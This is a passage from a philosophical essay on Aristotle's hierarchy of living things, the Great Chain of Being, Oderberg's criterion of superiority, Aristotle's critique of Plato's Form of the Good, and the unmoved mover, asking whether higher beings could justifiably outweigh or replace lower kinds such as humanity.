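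The reply defeats the objection from origin, but a machine's source of change must still belong to it because of what it is, a test that the self-curing doctor fails. A program that rewrites its own code might fail it too. Aristotle gives another mark of soul in *De Anima* II.4, where he argues against people who think that fire causes growth. Fire grows as long as it has fuel, while a living thing grows to a certain size and proportion. By this standard, a system that acquired more and more resources would resemble a fire more than a plant. It would be more like a plant if it maintained its own form, repaired damage to it, and fared worse when it could not. The New Atlantis concedes that robots are a long way from thriving as a salamander or a succulent does.

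A machine that met this standard would have a good of its own, as an oak does, and premise 3 would no longer apply to it. It would then be better than a lifeless thing by Aristotle's ranking, but it would rank above the oak only if it also perceived or thought. Maintaining itself would not show that it did either.

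## The ladder of nature and the Great Chain of Being

Aristotle also compares whole groups of living things, ordering them in several ways for different purposes. Later thinkers combined his comparisons into what they called the *scala naturae*, or "ladder of nature", which rises from lifeless things through plants and animals to human beings and beyond.

### Gradual passage and grades of birth

Aristotle writes in *The History of Animals* VIII.1 (588b) that nature passes from lifeless things to animals by such small steps that we cannot fix the boundary or decide on which side of it an intermediate form belongs. Plants come next after lifeless things. They seem alive compared with a stone but lifeless compared with an animal, and some seem more alive than others. He finds the hardest cases in the sea, where the pinna, a large mussel, stays fixed to one spot and the razor-shell dies if it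 leaves its burrow. He thinks shellfish in general resemble plants compared with animals that move about.

In the same chapter, Aristotle likens humans to other animals. Some traits, such as courage and gentleness, differ between them only in degree. Others are analogous. For example, humans have wisdom, and certain animals have some natural ability akin to it. He adds that a young child's soul hardly differs from an animal's.

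This gradual transition is probably compatible with *De Anima*, where a thing either has perception or lacks it. In the Greek of 588b, Aristotle describes the boundary as "escaping notice", which suggests that there is one, even if we can't tell which side of it a razor-shell is on. The English translation also places plants next "in the upward scale", but Aristotle mentions no scale, only a continuous transition.

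Aristotle does grade animals by perfection in *On the Generation of Animals* II.1, where he sorts them by what they bring into the world.

| Grade | What the parent produces | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Live young, formed as such from the start | Humans, horses, dolphins |
| 2 | Live young, from eggs laid inside the parent | Cartilaginous fishes, such as sharks |
| 3 | A complete egg, which does not grow after laying | Birds, tortoises, most snakes |
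| 4 | An incomplete egg, which grows after laying | Scaly fishes, crustaceans, octopuses |
| 5 | A grub, which later becomes like an egg | Insects |

Aristotle explains the grades by the animals' physical make-up. The more perfect animals are hotter and moister, and a soft lung full of blood is the sign of heat. But heat and moisture do not always go together. Birds are hotter than sharks but also drier, and the shark ranks above the bird because it bears live young, though heat alone would put the bird first.

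Aristotle acknowledges that his classes "admit of much cross-division". A human being has two feet, like a bird, but bears live young, like a dolphin, which has no feet. He rejects feet as a basis for the division because they do not explain reproduction, which is his subject. Someone asking a different question could sort the same animals differently.

### What exists for the sake of what

In a chapter of the *Politics* on how households get their property (I.8), Aristotle claims that lower creatures exist for the benefit of higher ones, a claim he does not make in any of the passages above. He observes that nature provides food for the young, in the egg or as milk, and infers that it provides for grown creatures too. He says that plants exist for the sake of animals, and the other animals for the sake of man, the tame ones for use and food, and most of the wild ones for food, clothing and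 tools. He concludes that since nature makes nothing incomplete or in vain, it must have made all animals for the sake of man (1256b15–22).

This is hard to reconcile with Aristotle's account of a thing's nature as a source of change within it. An oak's nature explains why it produces acorns, but not why the acorns should feed a pig. According to *Teleology across natures*, the difficulty in the passage is that a thing's own nature cannot by itself explain why the thing furthers the goals of something else.

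David Sedley tried to resolve the difficulty in a 1991 article by treating the world as a single system with its own nature. On his reading of *Physics* II.8, winter rain falls partly to make the crops grow, and summer heat comes partly to ripen the olives. Human beings are the ultimate beneficiaries of this system, but only in the region below the moon, since god is the best thing in the cosmos as a whole. Knoll (2022) defends this reading in *Teleology in Aristotle's Practical Philosophy* and supports it with a generalization from *Politics* VII.14 that the worse always exists for the sake of the better.

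Other scholars, including Martha Nussbaum, hold that Aristotle uses ends to explain only the structure and workings of individual organisms. Johnson (2005), in *Aristotle on Teleology*, grants that plants and animals are useful to us but insists that their natural ends are "intrinsically valuable". He relies on *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.7, where Aristotle denies that man is the best thing in the cosmos and says that what is healthy and good differs for men and fish. Knoll replies that Sedley never claimed that man is the best thing in the cosmos, and that a fish can have a good of its own while its ultimate purpose is to be our food.

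Knoll is right that a fish could have both purposes, but the argument in *Politics* I.8 is weak evidence that it has the further one. A fish that lives and breeds has not existed in vain, even if nobody catches it. Aristotle's biology contains at least one case where a creature's structure serves others, though it serves the creature's prey and not human beings. In *Parts of Animals* IV.13 he suggests that sharks have their mouths on the underside partly to preserve other animals, which can escape while the shark turns over.

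Aristotle also justifies human rule over animals by appealing to the animals' own good. In *Politics* I.5 he says that tame animals are better off under human rule because it keeps them alive, but he does not say what wild animals gain from being hunted.

Aristotle's *Metaphysics* XII.10 (1075a) gives a less one-sided picture of the whole. He asks whether the good of the universe is something separate from it or the orderly arrangement of its parts, and answers that it is probably both, as in an army. An army's good lies in both its order and its general, but more in the general, because the order depends on him and not the reverse. Fishes, birds and plants are all "ordered together in some way, but not in the same way". He then compares the universe to a household, where most of what the free members do is laid down for them, while the slaves and animals contribute little to the common good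 and mostly act at random.

If we take Aristotle's comparison of the world to an army seriously, the lower ranks are part of the good of the whole, though not equally, because an army of only generals would have no order for anyone to lead. The leader, however, does not need them. If all fish disappeared, the order of the world would be poorer, but Aristotle's god would lose nothing.

### From Plato and Aristotle to the Great Chain

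Medieval and early modern thinkers combined these orderings with an idea from Plato to form what Alexander Pope, in his *Essay on Man*, called the "Vast Chain of Being". The historian Arthur Lovejoy traced the idea in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) and divided it into three principles, which Oderberg (2021) sets out in *Restoring the hierarchy of being*. According to the principle of plenitude, every conceivable kind of living thing exists. According to the principle of continuity, every possible kind intermediate between two others also exists. According to the principle of gradation, all things form a single order ranked by degree of perfection.

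Plenitude implies continuity, because a missing intermediate would be a possible kind that did not exist. But it does not imply gradation, because even if a world contained every possible creature, they might not form a single order of perfection.

Lovejoy credited Aristotle with the principles of continuity and gradation, though Aristotle held weaker versions of both. In *The History of Animals*, Aristotle describes gradual transitions among creatures he knew, but he does not say that every possible intermediate exists. His five grades of birth place hundreds of species in the same grade.

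Lovejoy traces plenitude to Plato's *Timaeus*, where a divine craftsman makes the world because he is good, and a good being, free of envy, wants everything to be as much like himself as possible (29e–30a). His model is a living being that includes all the kinds of living creature. Once he has made the gods, he tells them that three mortal kinds are still missing, those of the air, the water and the land, and that without them the heaven will be incomplete (41b–c). Plato mentions only four broad kinds, so extending this speech to every conceivable species takes some interpretation. But he already gives the reason for making the lower kinds, which is that a world containing only the best creatures would lack something.

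Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle accepted the principle of plenitude. Lovejoy thought he did not, and cited, among other passages, *Metaphysics* XII.6, where Aristotle says that what has a potentiality need not actualize it (1071b13). Jaakko Hintikka disagreed, most fully in *Time and Necessity* (1973). He argued that Aristotle accepted the principle in a temporal form, on which every genuine possibility is realized at some point in infinite time. His evidence includes *Metaphysics* IX.4, where Aristotle objects to saying that something is possible but will never be (1047b3–6). On this reading, the passage in XII.6 means only that a power may go unexercised at a particular time.

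The argument in XII.6 does not favor either of them. Aristotle is trying to show that eternal motion needs a mover that is always active, since even a temporary pause would break the motion. *On Interpretation* 9 is harder for Hintikka to explain, because Aristotle says there that a cloak could be cut up but will wear out first (19a12–18). One can reply that the principle concerns kinds of event, and people do cut up other cloaks.

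The dispute matters less for living things than it might seem. Aristotle believes that "there is always a class of men and animals and plants", so the kinds that exist now have always existed and always will. Neither Lovejoy nor Hintikka attributes to him the view that every conceivable kind exists, or that anyone ought to create the missing ones.

### Why the chain needs its lower links

Gradation by itself might seem to imply that higher beings should replace lower ones. If an angel is better than a stone, and the value of a world is the sum of the values of the things in it, then a world improves each time an angel replaces a stone, and the best world contains no stones.

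Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, rejected the conclusion in his commentary on the *Sentences* of Peter Lombard (I, d. 44, q. 1, a. 2). He grants that an angel, considered absolutely, is better than a stone, but he thinks that two natures are better than one, so a universe with angels and other things is better than a universe with angels alone. For him, the perfection of a universe depends on the diversity of natures that fill the different degrees of goodness, and multiplying individuals of one nature does not increase it in the same way. Since Aquinas also holds that each angel is its own species, a universe of angels would still contain many species, but it would lack the lower degrees of goodness.

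Aquinas argues in the *Summa Theologiae* (I.47.1), in a passage that Oderberg quotes, that God made creatures to communicate and represent his goodness, and made many kinds because no single creature could represent it adequately. Goodness that is simple in God is "manifold and divided" in creatures, so one creature supplies what another lacks, and even a stone can add something to the world that a superior creature such as an angel does not.

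Leibniz extended the point to conflicts between creatures. In section 118 of the *Theodicy* (1710), answering the philosopher Pierre Bayle, he grants that the happiness of intelligent creatures is the principal part of God's design, because they resemble God most, but he denies that anyone can prove it is God's only aim. God certainly values a man more than a lion, Leibniz writes, but we can hardly be certain that God prefers one man in every respect to the whole species of lions. Even if God did, he adds, it would not follow that the interests of some number of men should outweigh a disorder spread through countless other creatures. He regards the opposite view as a remnant of the old maxim that everything exists for man alone. A few sections later he defends variety by remarking that nobody would call it reasonable to fill a library with a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil and nothing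 else.

Leibniz says only that we cannot be certain, and he is discussing what God prefers, not what lions may claim from us. Still, the passage bears directly on step 6 of the argument, which gives the greater claim to whatever has the greater intellect. Leibniz ranks creatures by their likeness to a divine intellect, yet he does not accept that one member of a higher species outweighs a whole lower species. If one man need not outweigh all lions, then a being as far above us as we are above lions need not outweigh all of humanity.

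### Plenitude as a guide to action

As a claim about what exists, Lovejoy's principle of plenitude gives nobody a reason to act. If every possible kind is guaranteed to exist, no kind needs our protection. Thomas Jefferson drew roughly this conclusion about the mammoth, whose bones had turned up in North America. In *Notes on the State of Virginia* he refused to count it as extinct, because he thought that no race of animals had ever died out and that no link in nature was weak enough to break. The animals were in fact extinct, as are most species that have ever lived.

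The principle can guide action only if it becomes a claim about what ought to exist, and that claim is too demanding. It would count against eradicating smallpox and give us a reason to create every parasite we could design. A defender can instead hold the weaker view that variety has some value, which we must weigh against other things. That view is easier to believe, but it no longer settles whether we should keep any particular kind.

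The modest view also protects kinds rather than individuals. On Aquinas's account, more individuals of the same nature add little to the perfection of the universe. A few thousand people on one island would fill the human grade as well as eight billion do, so the argument from variety supports humanity's survival without giving most people a claim to stay alive. We need a different argument against killing them, one that starts from the good of each person.

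Aquinas's argument also does not show which lower kinds a world needs. He thinks God could have made things better than any he made, and that goodness requires many diverse creatures, but not every possible one. If another rational animal took our place, the range of degrees of goodness might be just as full. And the argument depends on a creator who wants creatures to represent his goodness. Aristotle's god creates nothing, so an Aristotelian who wants to defend the lower grades would have to start from the order described in *Metaphysics* XII.10.

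Seventeenth- and eighteenth-century writers also used the chain to argue that everyone should stay in their place. Lovejoy explains that if each link is what it is because of its limitations, then man has a duty not to try to rise above his own, and political reform looks futile. Samuel Richardson's novel *Pamela* includes verses that describe the meanest slaves as useful "by their sweat, to feed the rich". Oderberg argues that this reasoning confuses the essence of a kind with the essence of a role. The role of monarch has an essence, but the person who holds it has the same human essence as a serf. This distinction removes the chain's apparent support for fixed social ranks, though Oderberg leaves open whether some social hierarchies might have other justifications.

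### The ladder after Darwin

In 1745, the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet tried to arrange nature in a single column. He placed eels above water snakes, gall insects above tapeworms, and stones above salts. By then, according to Lovejoy, some thinkers had already begun to treat the chain as a process in time, in which the higher kinds develop after the lower ones. Friedrich Schelling later placed even God within the process. This change weakens the case for the lower kinds. Each kind is needed if together they make up a complete world, but if they are stages on the way to something better, we might leave the lower ones behind without regret.

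Darwin's theory replaces the ladder with a branching tree, on which every living species is the tip of a branch. Jellyfish are not an early stage on the way to humans, since their ancestors have been evolving for as long as ours have. Natural selection can also take powers away. Cave fish lost their sight and tapeworms lost their guts because their ancestors did better without them. Aristotle's second measure of perfection also lacks support, since live birth evolved many times in lizards and snakes and so does not mark out one higher group.

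In an 1837 notebook, Darwin called it absurd to speak of one animal as higher than another. He observed that we rank animals with the most developed intellects highest, but a bee would no doubt use instincts. His remark shows why biology cannot supply the ranking. Biology can describe which powers each animal has and how they arose, but not which powers are better, so it cannot refute someone who thinks understanding is better than digestion. It refutes only the idea that species form a single line, or that evolution has been climbing one.

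### Oderberg's criterion of superiority

Oderberg accepts that Bonnet's ranking was a mistake and defends a much coarser one, which ranks only very general kinds: inorganic bodies, plants, animals, humans, angels and God. He keeps gradation but gives up the strong forms of plenitude and continuity. He argues only that the hierarchy is coherent if angels and God exist, not that they do. His basic idea is that one kind is superior to another if it can do everything the other can do, and more.

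His definition gives two ways in which a kind can be superior to another:

1. It has all the other's general powers and some further ones, which the shared powers do not wholly explain.
2. The two share only some general powers, or none, and its remaining powers are neither identical to nor wholly explained by the other's powers, or by those of some third kind that it outranks in the first way.

The first clause places plants above rocks, animals above plants and humans above the other animals. A dog feeds and grows as a plant does, but it also perceives, and Oderberg thinks feeding and growing cannot wholly explain perception. Bats are not superior to dolphins, however, because although only bats can fly, flight is a variation on the limbs mammals share, so the powers the two have in common explain the difference.

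Oderberg needs the second clause for angels, which think but have no bodies. Humans have some powers that angels lack, such as digestion. He answers that our animal nature wholly explains these powers. He counts step-by-step reasoning among them, since creatures with sense organs must piece together what an angel grasps at once. Nothing below angels explains their bodiless understanding in this way.

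The ranking depends heavily on the claim that lower powers cannot fully explain higher ones, which Oderberg assumes and does not argue for at length. If chemistry fully explains growth, plants rank no higher than rocks, and if the workings of animal awareness explain thought, humans rank no higher than dogs. He says he is not addressing readers who think lower powers can fully explain higher ones.

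Oderberg also has to decide which powers are general enough to count. Plants make food from light, which dogs cannot do, but he dismisses this advantage because photosynthesis is just one form of nutrition. One could equally call reasoning just one form of cognition, and then humans would have no general power that dogs lack. He would reply that the abstractness of rational thought sets it apart from awareness, so the choice of powers rests on the same assumption about explanation. He concedes that the standard of generality is somewhat vague and depends on our interests.

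The second clause also seems to give contradictory rankings when two kinds have nothing in common, as Oderberg believes of angels and dogs. An angel outranks a dog because nothing in a dog explains an angel's intellect. But the dog also outranks the angel, because nothing in an angel explains a dog's perception, and Oderberg himself assumes that the powers of plants and rocks don't wholly explain it either. He could avoid this by reading the clause more strictly, so that a kind fails if even one of its remaining powers belongs to something lower. The dog would then fail, since it feeds as plants do. But on that reading he would not have needed to explain human reasoning by the body, because digestion alone would have kept us below the angels. Alternatively, he could compare only kinds that share at least one power, but then his criterion would no longer rank a pure intellect above or below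 a dog.

Even where the criterion gives a clear answer, it ranks kinds only by the range of their powers. Oderberg sets aside how well a creature flourishes, how long it lives and whether it would survive a nuclear war, and declines to speculate about the hierarchy's implications. In his sense, "humans are superior to dogs" means that humans can do more kinds of thing. It does not imply that dogs exist for our sake, or that it would be better to have a human in a dog's place.

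## Why Aristotle denies a single Good and ties goodness to kinds

To say that it would be better to have a human in a dog's place, we need a sense of "better" that applies to both. Plato offered one, but Aristotle rejects it in *Nicomachean Ethics* I.6 (1096a11–1097a14), shortly before the function argument, and remarks that the task is uphill because friends of his introduced the Forms.

For Plato, a Form is a single unchanging thing that explains why many other things share a character. The Form of Justice explains why certain laws and people are just, and the Form of the Good explains why anything is good. In the *Republic*, the rulers of the ideal city come to see the Form of the Good at the age of fifty, after a long education, and then use it as a pattern for ordering the city, the citizens and themselves (540a). Plato places it beyond being "in dignity and power" (509b). Shields (2024)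 examines Aristotle's criticism at length in *Fractured Goodness*. In a draft chapter, *A View of a View of the Good*, he describes the Platonic Good as one and the same for all good things, whatever the context and whatever anyone thinks. In another, *Good, Bad, Better, Worse*, he points out that such a Form would also let us measure any two good things against each other, however different, by how close each comes to it.

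### The arguments against the Form

Readers have never agreed on how good Aristotle's arguments are. Some think they destroy Plato's theory, while others can hardly believe he meant them seriously. Shields reports in *Six Views of a View of a View of the Good* that the commentator J. A. Stewart was puzzled that Aristotle would attack a view close to his own, so Stewart took the target to be some lesser Platonist, or perhaps Plato's successor Speusippus.

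Aristotle says the Platonists posited no Form for things that stand in an order of prior and posterior, and so had no single Form for the numbers. He argues that good things stand in such an order too. We call some substances, qualities and relations good, and a substance (an independently existing thing, such as a horse) is prior to its qualities and relations because they cannot exist without it. So by the Platonists' own rule, no Form is common to all good things.

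In the *Eudemian Ethics* (I.8), Aristotle gives a reason for the rule that things ordered as prior and posterior have nothing in common that exists apart from them. The double is the first of the multiples. If the multiple itself existed separately, the double could not exist without it. The multiple itself would then be prior to the double, so the double would no longer be first (1218a1–8).

Shields objects in *A Series of Goods* that this argument uses "prior" in two senses. The double would depend on the multiple itself for its existence, but it would still be first in the sequence, which only requires coming before the triple. He suggests a better argument, which Aristotle never quite states. Platonists hold that the Form of the Good is itself good. It therefore joins the good things it was meant to explain, and the larger group needs another Form, which also joins the group, and so on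 without end. Plato had already raised this difficulty in the *Parmenides* (132a–b). It threatens every Form that has the character it explains.

A Platonist can escape the regress by denying that the Form is good in the way other things are. Taylor, in *Aristóteles critica a “ideia platônica”?*, similarly distinguishes a universal that comes after the things we apply it to from a Good that exists before them and gives them their being. But if good things are not good by resembling the Form, it is harder to say what closeness to it means, so the measure becomes unclear.

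The next argument uses the categories, Aristotle's list of the most general types of being. He finds good things in all of them, including god and intellect among substances, the virtues among qualities, the right amount among quantities, the useful among relations, and the right moment among times. If goodness were a single universal, he says, "good" would apply in only one category. A Platonist can deny this, because a term can apply across categories without changing its meaning. For example, a man, a colour and a date may all appear in the same letter, and "mentioned in the letter" means the same of each. Aristotle therefore needs to show that what makes things good differs from one category to another. His examples give this some support, since a moment is right because of what somebody can do in it, whereas god's goodness does not depend on any use we can make of him.

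Aristotle also argues that one Form would require one science of all goods, but several sciences study even a single kind of good, such as the right moment, which strategy studies in war and medicine in disease. Plato could reply that the missing science is the one his rulers have, and that how people divide up their studies proves little about what they study. In the *Eudemian Ethics* Aristotle denies that there is a single science of being or of the good, but he weakens the argument in *Metaphysics* IV.2 by defending a science of being, because everything that exists is either a substance or related to one. Shields observes in *Goodness qua Goodness* that if goods also depend on a central case, a science of goodness should be possible too.

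Platonists speak of "the good itself", and Aristotle asks what "itself" adds. A particular human being and "the human itself" have the same definition, so neither is more human than the other. Likewise, the good itself should be no more good than a particular good. Being eternal would not make it better, since a thing that stays white for a long time is no whiter than one that stays white for a day. Aristotle is right that duration alone does not make a thing better, but Plato can reply that the Form is better because nothing limits its goodness, whereas an act that is good in one situation may be disastrous in another.

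Aristotle seems willing to rank unchanging things above others. In *Eudemian Ethics* I.8 he complains that the Platonists start from numbers, whose goodness is disputable, to prove that health and justice are good. He says they should start from health, strength and temperance, which everyone counts as good, and go on to show "the greater nobility of what is unchanging". These familiar goods are cases of order and repose, and unchanging things have more of both, so unchanging things must be even better (1218a15–24). If this is his own view, his point about whiteness rules out ranking things by how long they last, but not by how well ordered they are.

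The Platonists might limit their claim to things that are good in themselves and leave out what is merely useful. Aristotle replies that if only the Form is good in itself, the Form is empty, because nothing else has the character it was meant to explain. If wisdom, sight and certain pleasures and honours are also good in themselves, one account of goodness should cover them all, as one account of whiteness covers snow and white lead. But he says that the accounts of what makes honour, wisdom and pleasure good are different.

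Most of Aristotle's case depends on this last premise, which he asserts without defending. A Platonist could look for a common account in the *Philebus*, where Plato suggests that measure and proportion make a mixture good (64d–e). But it is hard to see what proportion the smell of roses shares with the understanding of a theorem. If we call both worth having for themselves, we are only calling them good, not explaining what makes them so. Aristotle's position is stronger here, though a real common account would refute it.

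Aristotle's final argument is that the Form would be useless even if it existed. No human being could achieve or possess it, and he is looking for a good that we can attain. He also rejects the suggestion that we could use it as a pattern, because no craft does. He cannot see how a weaver or a carpenter would work better for having seen the Form. Even a doctor studies human health, or rather the health of a particular patient, and not health in general, since "it is individuals that he is healing". Mouzala (2017) argues in *Aristotle’s Criticism of the Platonic Idea of the Good in Nicomachean Ethics* that the whole criticism culminates in this practical argument, and that it is directed against any universal Good as well as Plato's Form.

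Aristotle is right that knowing the Form of the Good would not help a weaver weave, but Plato never claimed it would. In the *Laches* (195c–d), one of his characters says that doctors know what is healthy but not whether a given patient would be better off living or dying. Someone has to judge when the products of the crafts are worth having, and Plato gives that task to the rulers. Aristotle agrees that the crafts need direction and assigns it to politics, which aims at the human good. So the two disagree about whether a ruler needs to know anything more general than what is good for human beings. Aristotle's argument does not rule out studying the Form, but it means Plato must explain what a ruler would do differently after seeing it.

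### Focal cases and analogy

Although Aristotle denies that goods have a common nature, he does not think "good" is ambiguous in the way "bank" is, since good things do not seem to share a name by chance. He suggests that they may all derive from one good, all contribute to one good, or be one by analogy, "as sight is in the body, so is reason in the soul" (1096b26–29). He then leaves the question to another branch of philosophy.

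In *Metaphysics* IV.2, Aristotle explains the idea behind the first two suggestions. We call a diet healthy because it produces health and a complexion healthy because it is a sign of health. The word has a different meaning in each case, but both meanings refer to the health of a body, which scholars call the focal case. Many human goods fit this pattern. Money and exercise are good because they contribute to a happy life, so happiness is the focal case. We can rank such goods because a means is worth choosing for the sake of its end.

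An analogy, by contrast, needs four terms and likens two relations, such as that of sight to the body and that of intellect to the soul. Each is good as a power to discern what is there, but we cannot tell from the comparison whether intellect is better than sight. Similarly, swimming well may be to a trout what reasoning well is to a human being, and we can accept this without ranking trout and humans.

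Both patterns are compatible with tying goodness to kinds, as Achtenberg does when she treats virtue as a completion. Aristotle applies the idea to happiness in *Eudemian Ethics* I.7. He writes that no horse, bird or fish is happy, but that each can have a better or worse life by sharing in good things in some other way (1217a24–29).

### "Good" and "big": Geach, Foot and Thomson

The philosopher Peter Geach defended a similar view in *Good and Evil* (1956) by examining how the word "good" works. A red book is red and is a book, and two people can check these facts separately. I can see that it is red, and a colour-blind friend can see that it is a book. "Big flea" can't be split up this way. A flea is an animal, so if a big flea were simply big and a flea, it would be a big animal. Geach calls words like "red" predicative and words like "big" attributive, and he argues that "good" is always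 attributive. Nobody can find out that something is a good car by learning separately that it is good and that it is a car, because in his view nothing is simply good, only a good thing of some kind.

Geach compares "good" with "the square of" rather than concluding that it is ambiguous or merely expresses approval. We cannot square every number by multiplying it by the same number, but once we know the number, its square is fixed. Likewise, once we know what a knife or a stomach is, we can work out what a good one is like, whatever our tastes. For the same reason, Geach thinks it senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was simply a good or bad event. It was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him.

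Two later philosophers developed the idea. Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), derived the standard for a living thing from the way its species lives. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats its share but takes no part in the hunt is defective. She distinguished this natural goodness from the goodness we find in plants and animals that serve our purposes. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Normativity* (2008) that Geach's formula was too narrow, because a person can be good at chess and a drink can be good for a sore throat. She kept the main point, that whatever is good is good in some way. She also noted that only some kinds set standards. Anyone who knows what a toaster is knows roughly what a good one does, but there is nothing a pebble has to do to be a good pebble.

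Shields doubts that Aristotle clearly drew Geach's distinction, and a Platonist can reject it. A thumbscrew may be excellent of its kind, yet many people would still call it bad without qualification. Geach would ask them to supply a noun or say for whom it is bad. They can usually do so, in this case by saying that it is bad for the victim.

The comparison with "big" also proves less than it seems to. A small elephant does not count as a big animal just because it is bigger than a big flea, but we can still compare their sizes. If "good" works like "big", one kind of thing might still be better than another, provided that some measure of goodness applies to both, as size does to the elephant and the flea. Plato thought that closeness to the Form was that measure. Aristotle rejects the Form, so he needs some other basis for comparison if he is to rank kinds.

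### Humans, fish and the heavens

Aristotle does rank kinds, in the same passage where he says most clearly that their goods differ, *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.7 (1141a20–b2). There he argues that philosophical wisdom is different from politics and from practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about one's own good. White and straight are always the same, he says, but what is healthy or good differs for humans and for fish, so what is wise is always the same, while what is practically wise varies. People even attribute practical wisdom to animals that show foresight about their own lives. If wisdom meant knowledge of one's own good, each species would have a different wisdom, just as no single art of medicine covers every living thing.

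But Aristotle begins this argument by saying that it would be strange to think politics the best knowledge, "since man is not the best thing in the world". He ends by saying that it makes no difference if humans are the best of the animals, because other things are far more divine, most obviously the bodies that make up the heavens. That is why people call Thales and Anaxagoras wise but not practically wise, since they know remarkable and divine things but neglect their own interests.

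These rankings conflict with a principle that Aristotle states elsewhere. In *Physics* VII.4 he says that we cannot ask whether a pen is sharper than a wine or a musical note, because "sharp" does not mean the same in each case. *Good, Bad, Better, Worse* brings out the problem with three claims that cannot all be true without qualification:

1. "Good" does not have a single meaning.
2. We can rank things as good only if "good" has the same meaning for each of them.
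3. We can rank good things as good.

Shields notes that even if no single measure covers all goods, there may still be measures that cover some of them. God, humans and fish are all substances, so the argument from the categories does not prevent Aristotle from ranking them. The argument about honour, wisdom and pleasure is harder to reconcile with such a ranking, because if two goods in one human life are good in different ways, a human and a fish are unlikely to share a measure.

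Aristotle's vocabulary suggests another solution. He calls the objects of wisdom in VI.7 the *timiotata*, the things most worthy of honour, and honour may be a separate scale from benefit. What is good *for* a fish differs from what is good for us, but one thing can deserve more honour than another whatever is good for either. In VII.1 Aristotle says that neither an animal nor a god has virtue, in the god's case because its state is higher than virtue. A god is therefore not an outstanding human being, and a human being does not fall short by failing to be a god. This reading fits the passage best, although it requires "best" in "the best thing in the world" to mean "most honourable".

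Honour of this kind calls for study and reverence, but it does not determine what we should give up. Aristotle ranks the heavenly bodies above human beings, yet he never suggests that anyone should die to add another star. If higher rank justified such sacrifices, we would owe them to the stars before we owed them to any superior mind.

Likeness to god would provide a more unified scale. God would be the focal case, and other things would be better the more they resembled him. Aristotle says in *Eudemian Ethics* I.7 that only beings with some share in the divine can be happy, and his god, unlike the Form, is a living being with an activity that others can partly share. But this scale brings back Plato's measure, with god in place of the Form. Anyone who adopts it must also explain how a trout that swims well resembles a thinker without a body, or else accept that swimming well is good in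 a way the scale does not measure.

Even if the scale works, it only measures how much each thing resembles god. It doesn't show that we ought to increase the total resemblance, though a Platonist may be willing to add that claim. Shields quotes the scholar John Cooper, who holds that anyone who knows the Form of the Good chooses by a single criterion: what is likely to bring the most rational order into the world as a whole. By that criterion, replacing a less rational creature with a more rational one could count as an improvement. Aristotle has no such criterion, and on his account a doctor tries to heal a particular patient, not to increase the amount of health in the world.

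Analogy gives the least support for trading one kind for another. It lets us say that a healthy trout is doing better as a trout than a sick man is as a man, but that hardly means we should save the trout instead of the man. Since analogy does not rank humans above fish, it also cannot account for what Aristotle says in VI.7.

Someone who favours such a trade might appeal instead to the value of the resulting world. Geach leaves a little room for this when he allows in a note that we should expect a good creator to make "a good world". But on his account we would first have to know what a world is for, or what makes one a good specimen, and he does not tell us.

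Knoll cites Aristotle's remark in *Politics* VII.14 that the worse exists for the sake of the better. Aristotle makes it while discussing the parts of the soul, where the part that obeys reason and the part that has it belong to one person and share that person's good. A human being does not share a good in this way with a fish or with some superior creature, so the remark does not seem to supply the missing premise.

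Tying goodness to kinds does not protect the weaker party, however. If practical wisdom is always about the good of the creature that has it, a fish's good gives us no reason to spare the fish unless sparing it matters to a good human life. Likewise, a being superior to us would have no reason to spare us unless our survival mattered to its good. To say that either we or the superior being would be wrong to destroy the other, we would need more than VI.7 offers, such as a principle of justice between kinds.

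## The unmoved mover and the thinking that thinks itself

Aristotle puts god at the top of his ranking, but his argument for god starts from motion, not from the ranking. In *Metaphysics* XII he argues that something must keep motion going for ever, and only then asks what that being's life is like.

### From eternal motion to an unmoved mover

Aristotle argues in *Metaphysics* XII.6 that motion had no beginning. If time had begun, there would have been something before it, and "before" already implies time. Time depends on motion, so motion is eternal too. He thought that only circular motion could continue forever without a break, and that we could observe it in the outermost heaven, the sphere that carries the fixed stars around the earth.

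An eternal motion needs a mover that never fails. A mover that had the power to cause motion might not use it. Even a mover that was using its power could not guarantee eternal motion if its nature were only a power, because what exists potentially may at some time not exist. Aristotle concludes that there must be a mover "whose essence is actuality", with no unused capacity. It also has no matter, since matter is a capacity to become something else.

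Aristotle considers the objection that power seems to come before activity, since whatever acts must be able to act, while many things have powers they never use. He replies that if power came first, there might have been nothing at all, because everything could have been capable of existing without yet existing. He adds that wood does not move itself but needs a carpenter to work on it.

This argument has not held up well. Time could have had a first moment with nothing before it, as the counting numbers have a first member. Physicists since Newton have held that a moving body needs no mover to keep it moving. Aristotle himself did not always appeal to an unmoved mover. De Filippo (1994), in *Aristotle's identification of the Prime Mover as God*, notes that *On the Heavens* I.9 explains the heavens' circular motion by natural place, without appealing to a soul or an external mover. Aristotle's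 account of the mover's life can be understood without the astronomy, but the astronomy was his main reason for believing that such a being exists.

In XII.7 Aristotle explains how something can cause motion without moving. The outermost heaven moves other things and is itself in motion, so it must be an intermediate link, and something unmoved must come first. Objects of desire and thought cause motion without moving, as a cup of water on a table can bring a thirsty man across the room. The unmoved mover likewise causes motion "as being an object of love".

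It seems odd that the heaven should rotate out of love for a god that does not. De Filippo answers that the heaven imitates god mainly by contemplating, but that it is also a spherical body and would leave its capacity to rotate unrealized if it stood still. So a lower thing becomes like god by being fully active as the kind of thing it is. This would explain how a trout that swims well resembles a god that thinks and has no body. But every thriving creature would then resemble god in this respect, and we still need a reason to think that some creatures' activities resemble god's more than others' do.

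Reece, in *Aristotle on Divine and Human Contemplation*, points out that the heaven may not literally love or think about anything. Aristotle also says that plants and the elements "desire" to share in what is eternal, though he does not believe they have desires. He may mention the object of love only to illustrate what an unmoved mover is like.

### A class of higher beings

Aristotle's God is one of many unmoved movers. The sun, the moon and the planets follow paths too complicated for a single rotation, so the astronomers Eudoxus and Callippus analysed each path into the rotations of several nested spheres. Callippus's version needs 33 spheres. In XII.8 Aristotle adds 22 that cancel out some of these rotations, so that the spheres of one planet do not disturb those of the planet below. This makes 55 spheres, and he thinks it reasonable to suppose that there are as many unmoved movers.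 He says that without some of the extra motions of the sun and moon there would be 47 spheres, although the subtraction seems to give 49.

"Higher than human" therefore describes a whole class of beings for Aristotle. It includes the movers, which he ranks first, second and so on, following the order of the heavenly motions, and the stars and planets, which he calls divine.

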